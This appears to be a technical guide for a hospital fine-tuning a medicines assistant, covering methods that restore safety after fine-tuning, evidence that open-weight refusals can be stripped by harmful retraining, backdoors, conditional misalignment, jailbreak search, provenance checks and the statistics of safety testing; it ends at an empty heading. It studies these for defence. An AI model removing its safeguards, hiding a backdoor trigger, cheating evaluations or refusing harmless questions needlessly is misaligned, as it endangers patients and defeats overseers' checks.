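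The one tuned version that patients will use needs the full set of tests, with enough prompts to support the hospital's claims about it. The other versions show how much the result depends on chance. If their results differ widely, a good result this year is no reason to expect another when the hospital retrains the model on next year's questions.

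## Restoring safety after fine-tuning

If the hospital's tests show that its tuned model refuses fewer dangerous requests, the hospital can protect the next training run or repair the model it already has. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) classifies defences by whether they act during the developer's safety training, during later fine-tuning, or afterwards. Only the developer can act before release, while the deployer controls the other two stages. However, a deployer that tunes a model on the developer's service can usually change only the training data.

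### Mixing safety examples into the training data

The simplest protection is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the fine-tuning data. *GR-SAP* (2026) sets their share of the training set, r, to 0.1 by default, so a set of 4,000 would contain 400 safety examples and 3,600 pharmacists' answers. The hospital wouldn't need the developer's safety examples, because GR-SAP uses synthetic ones. Where possible, half of these examples are difficult cases that had drawn unsafe responses, because a random sample would contain few such cases.

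Alssum and colleagues tested mixing safety examples into fine-tuning data. They tuned a safety-trained LLaMA2-7B on maths problems, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The harmful-response rate was 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.8% when they added safety examples equal to 5% of the data. The model solved 21.4% of the maths test with the safety examples and 22.4% without them.

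Restoring safety after fine-tuning usually makes a model refuse more requests needlessly. *DataRx* (2026) found this pattern in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The choice of safety data also mattered. A few examples from Aegis, a public collection, sharply reduced harmful responses. Adding more examples from BeaverTails, another public collection, made the models less safe, perhaps because some of its "safe" answers were poor. A hospital should therefore read a sample of any safety data before training on it.

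The most relevant medical test comes from Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol grade 100,000 replies from doctors on an online consultation service, and it rated 27.68% of them safe. It then rewrote 45,000 replies to make them safer while keeping them useful, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites. Most of the safety examples are therefore careful medical answers rather than refusals. The researchers varied how often training drew on this safety set instead of 50,000 unscreened replies. The table shows the share of answers that an AI judge rated safe on PatientSafetyBench, a set of risky patient questions. It also shows the score on HealthBench, which grades health answers against criteria written by doctors.

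| Share of training from the safety set | Llama-3.1-8B: safe answers | Llama-3.1-8B: HealthBench | Qwen3-8B: safe answers | Qwen3-8B: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.98% | 19.94% | 69.74% | 33.46% |
| 25% | 42.71% | 20.51% | 71.89% | 33.89% |
| 50% | 55.58% | 21.28% | 78.54% | 34.20% |
| 75% | 64.16% | 20.10% | 82.62% | 33.19% |
| 100% | 74.68% | 19.80% | 86.27% | 33.02% |

Shi and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and capability above 50%, but going from 50% to 100% lowered the Llama model's HealthBench score by only about 1.5 points while raising its safety score by 19 points. A hospital should probably accept that trade-off. At 100%, about one in four of the Llama model's answers was still unsafe. The table omits the untuned models, so it doesn't show whether any mixture restored their original safety. The researchers also used a single random seed and did not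 report needless refusals alongside these scores.

### Limiting what the model forgets

Continual learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones. Alssum and colleagues treated safety as the old task and compared several of its methods. The best all-round performer was Dark Experience Replay (DER). Before tuning, the deployer runs a few hundred harmful prompts through the safe model and stores its logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. Tuning then minimises

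L = L_task + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where L_task is the ordinary error on the new examples, x is a stored prompt, z is the safe model's logits for it, f(x) is the current model's logits, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Plain mixing teaches the model only the words of a refusal. DER also preserves how strongly the safe model preferred those words to the alternatives.

Of the other methods in the table, A-GEM removes any part of a weight update that would increase the error on stored safety examples. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal response to each new question close to the original model's, without storing safety examples. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety. The table's results are for LLaMA2-7B after fine-tuning on harmless data.

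| Method | Harmful responses after maths | Maths problems solved | Harmful responses after programming | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The researchers measured needless refusals only in the harder test, where a tenth of the training data was harmful. After maths training, DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. But when a fifth of the data was harmful, LwF's harmful-response rate was 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER. A hospital whose pharmacists have checked every answer in its training data might reasonably prefer LwF, since DER's needless refusals would frustrate patients who ask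 about morphine for good reasons.

### Scoring training examples for risk

A deployer can also leave out the examples that do the most damage. The ranking method of Wang and colleagues, which separated harmless-looking examples so sharply on Qwen3-8B, needs two reference copies of the model, one trained to be safer and one trained on harmful answers. For each example, the software computes the weight update that the example alone would cause. In each part m of the model, it scales this update to length 1 and calls it u. The risk score is

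score = Σₘ (u · v_danger − u · v_safety)

where v_danger and v_safety are the directions from the starting weights towards the two copies, also scaled to length 1. A high score means that the example pulls the model towards the harmful copy.

To check the scores, Wang and colleagues split each dataset into five groups by risk and tuned a separate model on each. The harmful-response rate fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 comparisons. Scores computed on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 also worked on larger versions. The 32-billion-parameter version had a harmful-response rate of 28.91% after training on the riskiest group and 2.00% after training on the safest.

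The method is demanding, because the hospital would have to create a deliberately harmful model, guard it and delete it. A reward model, which rates the safety of each written answer, did nearly as well at separating the riskiest examples from the safest. The average gap between its riskiest and safest groups was 43.8 percentage points, against 49.9 for the full method, though it ranked the groups in between less reliably. The main experiments don't measure what a model loses when the high-scoring examples are removed, and some of those might be the pharmacists' best answers about overdoses.

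Shi and colleagues did measure usefulness. Their software learns a weight for each example so that training on the weighted data also preserves the model's performance on clinician-reviewed answers. Training on the highest-weighted 80% of 25,000 examples, instead of the full set, raised the Llama model's share of safe answers from 57.30% to 69.31% and its HealthBench score from 15.10% to 19.04%. But training on a random 80% raised the share of safe answers to 62.88%, so careful selection accounts for only about half of the gain in safe answers.

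### Repairing the weights

Repair is the natural choice when the hospital has bought a tuned model or can't repeat the training. SPECTRA, a method from Chhabra and colleagues, edits the weights directly without any training.

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Chhabra and colleagues average these over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a refusal direction r. Pushing the activations along r makes the model more likely to refuse. SPECTRA takes r from the original safety-trained model and writes it into a weight matrix W of the tuned model:

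W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Here α sets the strength of the edit, and Π keeps only the part of the matrix's output that is most active on harmful prompts. The edit changes the matrix's output from h to h + α(rᵀΠh)r. The added term should be large for harmful prompts and close to zero for harmless ones, without a separate filter to tell them apart.

The researchers repaired five public models, each fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B or Gemma 2 9B. The attack in the table is GCG, an automated search for text that bypasses a model's refusals.

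| Tuned model | Harmful responses in its own field | Harmful responses under attack | Change in needless refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.78% → 11.56% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.45% → 7.05% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% → 5.44% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.83% → 7.04% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 |

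Scores on two medical knowledge tests did not change, and scores on law and finance tests rose or fell by about three points or less. The largest loss was five points, for the finance version of Gemma on a general reading test.

The figures for needless refusals look excellent compared with those of five other editing and steering methods, whose average increases ranged from 7.5 to 94.0 points. But the test used 1,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, few of which a model would be likely to refuse. A hospital would need to repeat the test with questions such as how to dispose of leftover morphine.

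Another repair retrains the tuned model briefly on safety examples. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, did this with a single example, a refusal to help someone bypass security checks. They had tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries, which raised its harmful-response rate from 0% to 15.4%. The repair took about a minute of computing and returned the rate to 0%, with no loss on the database task. Antidote, which removes weights it identifies as harmful, left the rate at 10.8% in the same test. Retraining on safety examples also worked on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, which required ten examples.

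A method that restores safety in one test may fail in another. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Safe LoRA, which moves the tuned weights back towards a safe region, as restoring safety with little loss of performance. But when Alssum and colleagues tried it on a model tuned on film reviews and some harmful examples, 72.4% of the model's responses were still harmful.

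### Steering at run time

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model writes. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, propose a method called CREST for specialised models whose original version may be unavailable. It borrows its safety direction from any well-aligned general model, in their tests Llama-3.1-8B. For each question, it works as follows:

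1. The specialised model writes the first few tokens of its answer unaided.
2. The software compares the activations with those from known safe and unsafe answers and computes a threat score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the model carries on unaided. If not, the software changes the activations h for the next 50 tokens to h + αρd, where d is the safety direction translated into the specialised model's own terms, ρ is the usual size of the activations, and α grows with the threat score.
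4. The model finishes the answer unaided.

CREST reduced the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code that was insecure from 18% to 14%, while the better of two rival methods reduced it to 17%. With CREST, Mathstral-7B, a maths model, responded appropriately to 96% of a set of safety-sensitive prompts, up from 92%. Scores on coding, maths and medical exams changed by no more than one percentage point, and answers took 1.3 times as long.

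The medical result provides little evidence about restoring safety, because MedGemma 1.5, with 4 billion parameters, already refused 99% of unsafe patient questions before steering and refused 99% after. The researchers also barely steered this model, setting its maximum strength to 0.02, compared with 1.2 for the other two.

Steering can have unwanted side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) examined 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour often changed others. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering models to reduce needless refusals preserved most refusals of plainly harmful requests but made every model tested easier to jailbreak.

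### A model that refuses again may not be safe again

Suppose the hospital restores its assistant's refusal direction, and the assistant again refuses to explain how to hide a sedative in a relative's food. A patient who missed yesterday's warfarin then asks whether to double tonight's dose. This is an honest question, and the patient's safety depends on a correct answer. Restoring the refusal direction doesn't make the answer correct, because that direction contains no information about warfarin.

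Chhabra and colleagues' own analysis supports this caution. They found that the refusal signal in the medical Llama 2 had weakened mainly in layers before the one they edited. SPECTRA boosts the signal at the later layer but doesn't reverse the earlier changes or any other effects they had.

General safety data may not fix a specific problem caused by fine-tuning. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tuned four small models on 1,000 examples of sound advice about keeping and sharing data, such as telling researchers to publish theirs. The models then applied this advice to app users' private data. Their rate of unacceptable answers on such questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, while their scores on general safety tests hardly changed. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help,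 but adding about 50 examples on users' privacy brought the rate back to its original level.

The hospital's data could cause a similar mistake. Pharmacists may often tell patients not to worry about a missed vitamin tablet, and a model that gave the same advice about an epilepsy drug could cause a seizure. A few dozen correct answers about epilepsy drugs would fix this, but someone has to suspect the problem first.

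Tests can also miss a fault because they don't resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when it had to answer the same questions in a code template. A model given further training on up to 10,000 good conversations could also pass the standard test and still misbehave in the template. The hospital's data are not malicious, so this is mainly a reason to write some test questions in the same style as the training data.

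Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also needs its own test. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruct models were on average 3.7% more accurate than their pretrained versions, but had 13.1% higher calibration error. A good exam score after a repair therefore doesn't show that the assistant will say "I don't know" when it should.

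The studies of remedies measured few of the behaviours that matter most to the hospital.

| Study | What the models were tuned for | Sector-specific behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | Maths, film reviews, programming | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Everyday instructions | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Database queries, maths, summaries | None |
| Shi and colleagues | Patients' questions | Quality of health answers; harmful advice, overconfident diagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and stigma |
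| Chhabra and colleagues | Medicine, law, finance | Harmful responses in each field; knowledge tests |
| Gan and colleagues | Programming, maths, medicine | Insecure code; refusal of unsafe patient questions; a medical exam |

Shi and colleagues come closest to what an approver needs, and clinicians agreed with their AI judge on 88.8% of a sample. But they tested only single questions in English and combined the five risks into one rate. None of these studies' main results include separate figures for dosing errors, calibration or sending urgent cases to emergency care. Counting refusals can even hide a failure to send a patient to emergency care. If a patient with chest pain asks whether to take extra heart tablets, a refusal with no other advice counts as a success, even though the patient needs an ambulance.

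### Choosing a remedy

A deployer can work through the options in this order.

1. Try to avoid tuning. The hospital can give the original model its medicine leaflets to draw on, clear instructions and a few sample answers, then test it on real questions. It should decide beforehand how much better a tuned model would have to be. If tuning doesn't achieve that, the hospital should keep the original, whose published safety results still describe the weights in use.
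2. If tuning is worthwhile, protect the training run. Pharmacists check the answers and write safety examples of their own, including urgent symptoms, questions with no known answer and harmless questions that sound alarming. A safety share of 5% to 10% is a sensible start. A hospital that controls the training can add DER or LwF.
3. Repair the model if the hospital can't repeat the training, or if a protected run still loses refusals. SPECTRA needs the weights of both the tuned model and its safety-trained original. Brief retraining can work through a developer's service, and steering with CREST is possible when the original is unavailable. If the assistant gives wrong doses or misses emergencies, none of these is the right remedy, and the hospital should correct the training data or go back to the original model.
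4. Move a safeguard outside the model wherever one failure could cause serious harm and a rule or filter can catch it. The emergency message and a pharmacist-written table for missed doses both belong here. *HyperSafe* (2026) offers a more elaborate version, a safety classifier generated for each tuned model that leaves the model's weights unchanged. If neither the model nor an outside safeguard handles a dangerous question reliably, the assistant should pass it to a pharmacist.

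After any of these steps, the hospital has to rerun all its tests, including those the previous version passed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends this after every update, because no certificate can yet reliably show that a model is still safe after local fine-tuning.

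## Whether safeguards survive once the weights are public

A hospital that repairs its own model wants it to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can download the same weights and retrain their copies to comply, and the developer can't stop them. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that resist tampering. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations in a way that weakens its safeguards, by accident or on purpose. If a developer claims that its model is tamper-resistant, an approver should first ask what the safeguard is, because there is poor evidence that trained refusals resist tampering and better evidence for models that never learned the dangerous knowledge.

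Ordinary refusals hardly slow down anyone who wants to remove them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that released an open-weight model called Inkling the same month, concludes that refusals are not a durable safeguard once weights are public. It is still unclear whether special training before release can make safeguards more durable.

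### Two strategies for a built-in defence

Someone who tampers with a model wants it to become harmful but stay capable. A defence can try to stop it from becoming harmful or from staying capable. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 published defences by which of these they try to prevent.

Most of them try to make harmful training ineffective, an approach the paper calls anchoring. One method, Booster, simulates a step of harmful training before release and penalises the model if that step makes harmful answers more likely. Another, Vaccine, trains the model to refuse while disturbing its internal activations, so that the refusals become harder to remove.

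The other strategy, self-destruction, lets harmful training take effect but makes it ruin the model. CTRAP also simulates a harmful step, then trains the resulting model to output only a fixed error message in ordinary conversation. This is meant to leave anyone who trains the released model on harmful data with a useless model.

Both strategies require the developer to decide in advance what the attacker will do. Many of the defences minimise a quantity of this form:

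L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

Here θ is the set of weights the developer will release, and L_align is the usual training error on refusals and ordinary tasks. θ′ is the set of weights after a simulated attack, R is a penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. For anchoring, R is large if the model at θ′ has become more harmful. For self-destruction, R is large if the model at θ′ still works. In both cases, the penalty applies only at θ′, which may be a single step away from θ, so the formula doesn't account for how the model behaves after a thousand steps.

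Other defences protect the model against changes to its weights or activations up to a certain size, but an attacker can make larger ones. Still others scramble the internal features that harmful training would exploit, or link harmful learning to a loss of usefulness, but further training can rebuild the features or break the link. The developer acts once, before release, and the attacker then chooses how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from computer security that almost any realistic attacker who can make 100 attempts can also make 1,000.

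This argument gives a reason to expect such defences to fail, but it doesn't prove that they must. A defence might protect a region so large that leaving it takes more effort than the result is worth, so we need experiments to settle the question.

### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest experiment, tested 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with defences added by other researchers. The experiment covered nine kinds of tampering: two used fine-tuning on harmless data, six used deliberately harmful training, and one interfered with the model's activations while it ran.

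For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10%. The limit is relative, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5% after tampering. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each reply from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was, so an average of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model complied with 80% of requests.

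All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The limit on lost capability makes these results more worrying, because it excludes models that comply with every request but can no longer give useful answers. Without the limit, one harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

The added defences achieved little. TAR, the best of the five, lowered Llama's worst-case score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, the model with TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% without it, so few hospitals would want to use it. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, and none withstood the full range of tampering.

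Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. All these results concern refusals rather than missing knowledge. Each is the worst outcome of a deliberate search, so it shows what a persistent person can achieve rather than what typically happens when a model is in use.

### Six defences under longer training

Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker keeps training a defended model. They applied six defences to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained each defended model on harmful examples at three speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each run went through the same 9,000 examples three times, and the researchers measured harmfulness and capability during training.

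All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. A rise of 0.022 hardly shows that a defence failed, so the result is weaker than the count of 72 suggests. The table shows four runs at the fastest training speed. Capability is the share of correct answers on 600 general questions.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
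|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr 7B | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The Vaccine run was the worst for the defender, because the model became both more harmful and more capable. VAA, which trains the model to stay safe when the software shifts its weights, did much better. On Qwen3, the attacker ended up with a somewhat harmful model that answered general questions little better than guessing. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness low at all three speeds. But the defended Zephyr began with a capability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version, so its users would have had a much less capable model even before an attack.

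Llama 3.1 8B shows the more common outcome. At the fastest speed, its six defended versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version ended at 0.528.

The researchers did each run only once, with a single set of harmful examples, and tested six of the 15 defences. They also stopped after three passes through the data, so nobody knows whether VAA would have protected Zephyr for longer.

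Suppose a developer tells a hospital that its model "withstands 1,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning". The approver should ask for the full curve of harmfulness against fine-tuning steps, including results after step 1,000, and for the same curve from an undefended copy. If the undefended copy also stayed safe for 1,000 steps, the attack was weak and the defence may have done nothing. The developer should report capability alongside harmfulness at every point, starting with the model as released.

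The approver should also ask who ran the test. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best result when other teams test such defences is several hundred steps. An earlier study cited by Zloczower and colleagues overturned the published conclusions about two defences by changing details as small as the random seed. Even an accurate step count doesn't measure effort. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

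### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text, so that an attacker has to supply it. A model that has only learned to refuse still contains that knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) has the best results so far. Its models were pretrained on data filtered to remove text on biology topics that could serve both research and weapons. They did badly on proxy tests of biological-weapons knowledge, even after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to restore that knowledge. Their general abilities did not suffer. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

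OpenAI had less success with a milder measure, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that cut. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so the cut had no clear effect. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it. But "we filtered the training data" is too vague a claim to rely on. An approver should ask what the developer removed, how much the filter missed, and how well the model did on the removed subject after someone tried to teach it that subject again.

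The method also has limits that a better filter would not remove. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it when a document supplies it. Casper and colleagues point out that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about biological threats when given a suitable text. The approver of a product that looks things up therefore has to consider the documents the product can reach as well as the model.

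Filtering also seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to comply. Thinking Machines calls the approach an open research question, partly because a model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* asks whether filters can catch enough dangerous text at scale without discarding a lot of ordinary science.

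The developer could filter out knowledge of how to make a pathogen without making the medicines assistant less useful to the hospital. But the more relevant danger is that the assistant could help someone poison a relative, and the facts that would help are largely the ones a pharmacist needs. A model trained without data on which dose of paracetamol damages the liver couldn't warn a patient who has just taken that dose.

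### What developers test before release

Safeguards may not last, but a developer can at least find out what its model could do without them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of it to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

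Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while general ability held up. OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, then one of its strongest closed models. In biology, the altered model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, they scored about the same. In hacking, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below the "High" risk level in its safety policy, and these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

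OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release, but the paper does list the study's weaknesses. The training sets were small, the software tools around the model were basic, and the researchers did not try restoring the text that OpenAI had filtered out. Any of these could mean the model's true ceiling is higher than the tests showed. The paper also warns that a series of small capability increases across releases could add up to a serious risk. The result reflects the tools available in August 2025, and people can now combine the same weights with better ones.

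Few developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten most-downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. The documentation for six families mentioned filtering or curating data for safety. None mentioned training to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss's reported tests of a tampered version. The other nine developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but approvers can't use unpublished tests.

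The practice is spreading slowly. Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) both hold that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires this kind of test. Staff of the Chinese developer Z.AI helped write the second. An earlier Z.AI model was among the nine without published tampering tests. For GLM-5.3, released this year, the company first gave access to vetted security partners and published the weights only after its safety evaluations.

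These tests inform the decision to publish a model. They assess whether a copy stripped of its refusals would make the world more dangerous, usually by comparing it with models that anyone can already download. They show a hospital that the refusals can be removed, but not whether the model gives sound advice about warfarin. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) tells deployers not to rely on the model's refusals alone. It also advises against medical use without further fine-tuning, validation in the field and human oversight. However, fine-tuning is also a common way to weaken refusals.

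### The risks to a deployer that controls its weights

These experiments almost entirely concern people who hold the weights and want to remove the safeguards. Such people can't alter the copy on the hospital's server. Some patients who use the medicines assistant may find a wording that gets round a refusal, but they can't retrain the model. The worst-case score of 0.88 for the hospital's starting model is therefore a reason to reject any safety argument that depends on the weights being hard to change, but not a reason to reject the assistant.

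Three risks remain, and the most likely is that the hospital accidentally weakens the model's safety when fine-tuning it. Built-in defences may help more with this than against an attacker. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 in TamperBench, compared with 0.26 for a version with a defence called CRL. Another test limited training to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, which is closer to a hospital missing a few bad records than to an attack. Booster, adjusted to this test, cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on a Llama model. A hospital might reasonably choose a starting model with such a defence if it reduces capability only slightly, but the hospital would still have to test its own tuned version.

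An employee who can write to the server could replace the model with a copy stripped of its safeguards, and no known defence in the weights would reliably prevent this. The hospital has to rely on ordinary security, such as limiting who may change the file, requiring a second person to approve each change, and keeping a log that the person making the change can't edit. The same controls should cover the filter and the standing instructions, because an insider can do as much harm by switching off the overdose rule as by replacing the model.

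The remaining risk comes from downloading a model that a stranger has modified. A hospital might do this to get a version already tuned on medical text, or one compressed to fit a smaller machine. It can easily avoid the thousands of models tagged as stripped of their safeguards. But a modifier may also have removed safeguards without saying so, weakened them without noticing, or planted a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The hospital's tests would probably reveal missing refusals, but they would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since the testers don't know the trigger.

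### What provenance checks can settle

Provenance checks establish where a model came from. The simplest uses a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing even one weight produces a different code. If the code computed from the hospital's copy matches the one the developer published, the hospital's file is the same as the developer's.

| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
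|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Whether the file is exactly the one the developer published | Whether that file is safe; how a file that doesn't match differs |
| Heritage test, which compares the weights of two models | Whether one model probably descends from the other | What the modifier changed; the origins of a model merged from several others |
| Watermark, a hidden mark in the weights or behaviour | Whether a copy came from a particular source, if the mark is still there | The origin of an unmarked copy, since compression or fine-tuning can erase the mark |
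| Proof of training, a cryptographic record | Whether the developer followed a stated procedure, such as leaving out certain data | Whether the procedure made the model safe; the method is still too expensive for large models |

A heritage test on two models takes few resources, according to Casper and colleagues. It could show a hospital that a "medical" model descends from Granite, or expose a seller who passes off someone else's model as original work. But the test can't show that the safeguards survived, because a copy of Granite with its safeguards removed still descends from Granite. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants to hide a model's origin can, with some effort, defeat both heritage tests and watermarks. They add that the original developer's restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version, so the description on a download page is weak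 evidence of the model's permitted uses.

For the medicines assistant, the hospital should download the instruct model from the developer's account, check the fingerprint, and do any tuning or compression itself. After its last round of tuning, it should compute a new fingerprint, write it on the test report, and have the server check the file against it each time the assistant starts. The approver can then confirm that the model answering patients is the one the pharmacists tested. If the hospital wants to use a version modified by someone else, it should ask for the training data and the name of the exact original so it can repeat the work. Without those, the approver should refuse the model, even if it does well on the tests.

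## How much testing supports a safety claim

Suppose the hospital has settled on the version of its medicines assistant that patients will use. Before testing it, the hospital has to define a failure, which here is an answer that could seriously harm a patient who followed it. The hospital then asks that version 3,000 test questions, and pharmacists find no such answers. This result supports a claim about how often the assistant gives dangerous answers to questions like these. That claim is narrower than the one the hospital would like to make to its approver, which is that the assistant is safe.

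### What 3,000 clean tests show

Let p be the assistant's true failure rate. If the questions are independent, each one passes with probability 1 − p, and all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, so it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the answer is very close to p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The 95% means that an assistant with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time.

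Each failure raises the number of tests needed for the same claim.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

Whether an upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is low enough depends on how much the product is used. If the bound is 1 in 1,000, a product with 100 conversations a day could give a dangerous answer every ten days on average and still be within it. A national service with 100,000 conversations a day could give 100 dangerous answers a day.

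The arithmetic assumes that the hospital tests one version once. Suppose it has tuned ten versions with different random seeds, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. If it tests all ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have no failures, and the hospital might then present that version as proven. It should choose a version using one set of questions and test that version on a fresh set.

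After a repair, the count of clean tests starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Retesting only the question the assistant failed is therefore not enough.

### Graders that miss failures

If pharmacists take two minutes to read each answer, 3,000 answers take them 100 hours. The hospital may therefore use another language model as the grader. If this grader catches only a share s of the failures, a clean result supports a weaker bound:

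p < 3 / (s × n)

If the grader catches 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The hospital would need 3,750 clean tests to bring it back to 0.1%.

That correction is small, but it depends on knowing that the grader catches 80% of bad answers. One way to estimate the catch rate is to give the grader answers that pharmacists already know to be bad. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did something similar with an automated monitor that looks for cheating by models under test. It checked the monitor against cases people had identified by hand, and still reported its counts as lower bounds because the monitor might miss some. If the hospital's grader catches 40 of 50 known bad answers, its true catch rate could plausibly be between 66% and 90%. At 66%, the bound is about 0.15%.

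If pharmacists read a random sample of 300 answers that the grader passed and find nothing wrong, the rule of three shows only that fewer than 1% of the passed answers are bad. That upper limit is ten times the rate the hospital wants to claim. Testing the grader on the known bad answers gives more information for the same effort, provided those answers resemble the mistakes this assistant makes. A grader that spots a tenfold overdose may miss an outdated interaction warning.

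### Questions that repeat each other

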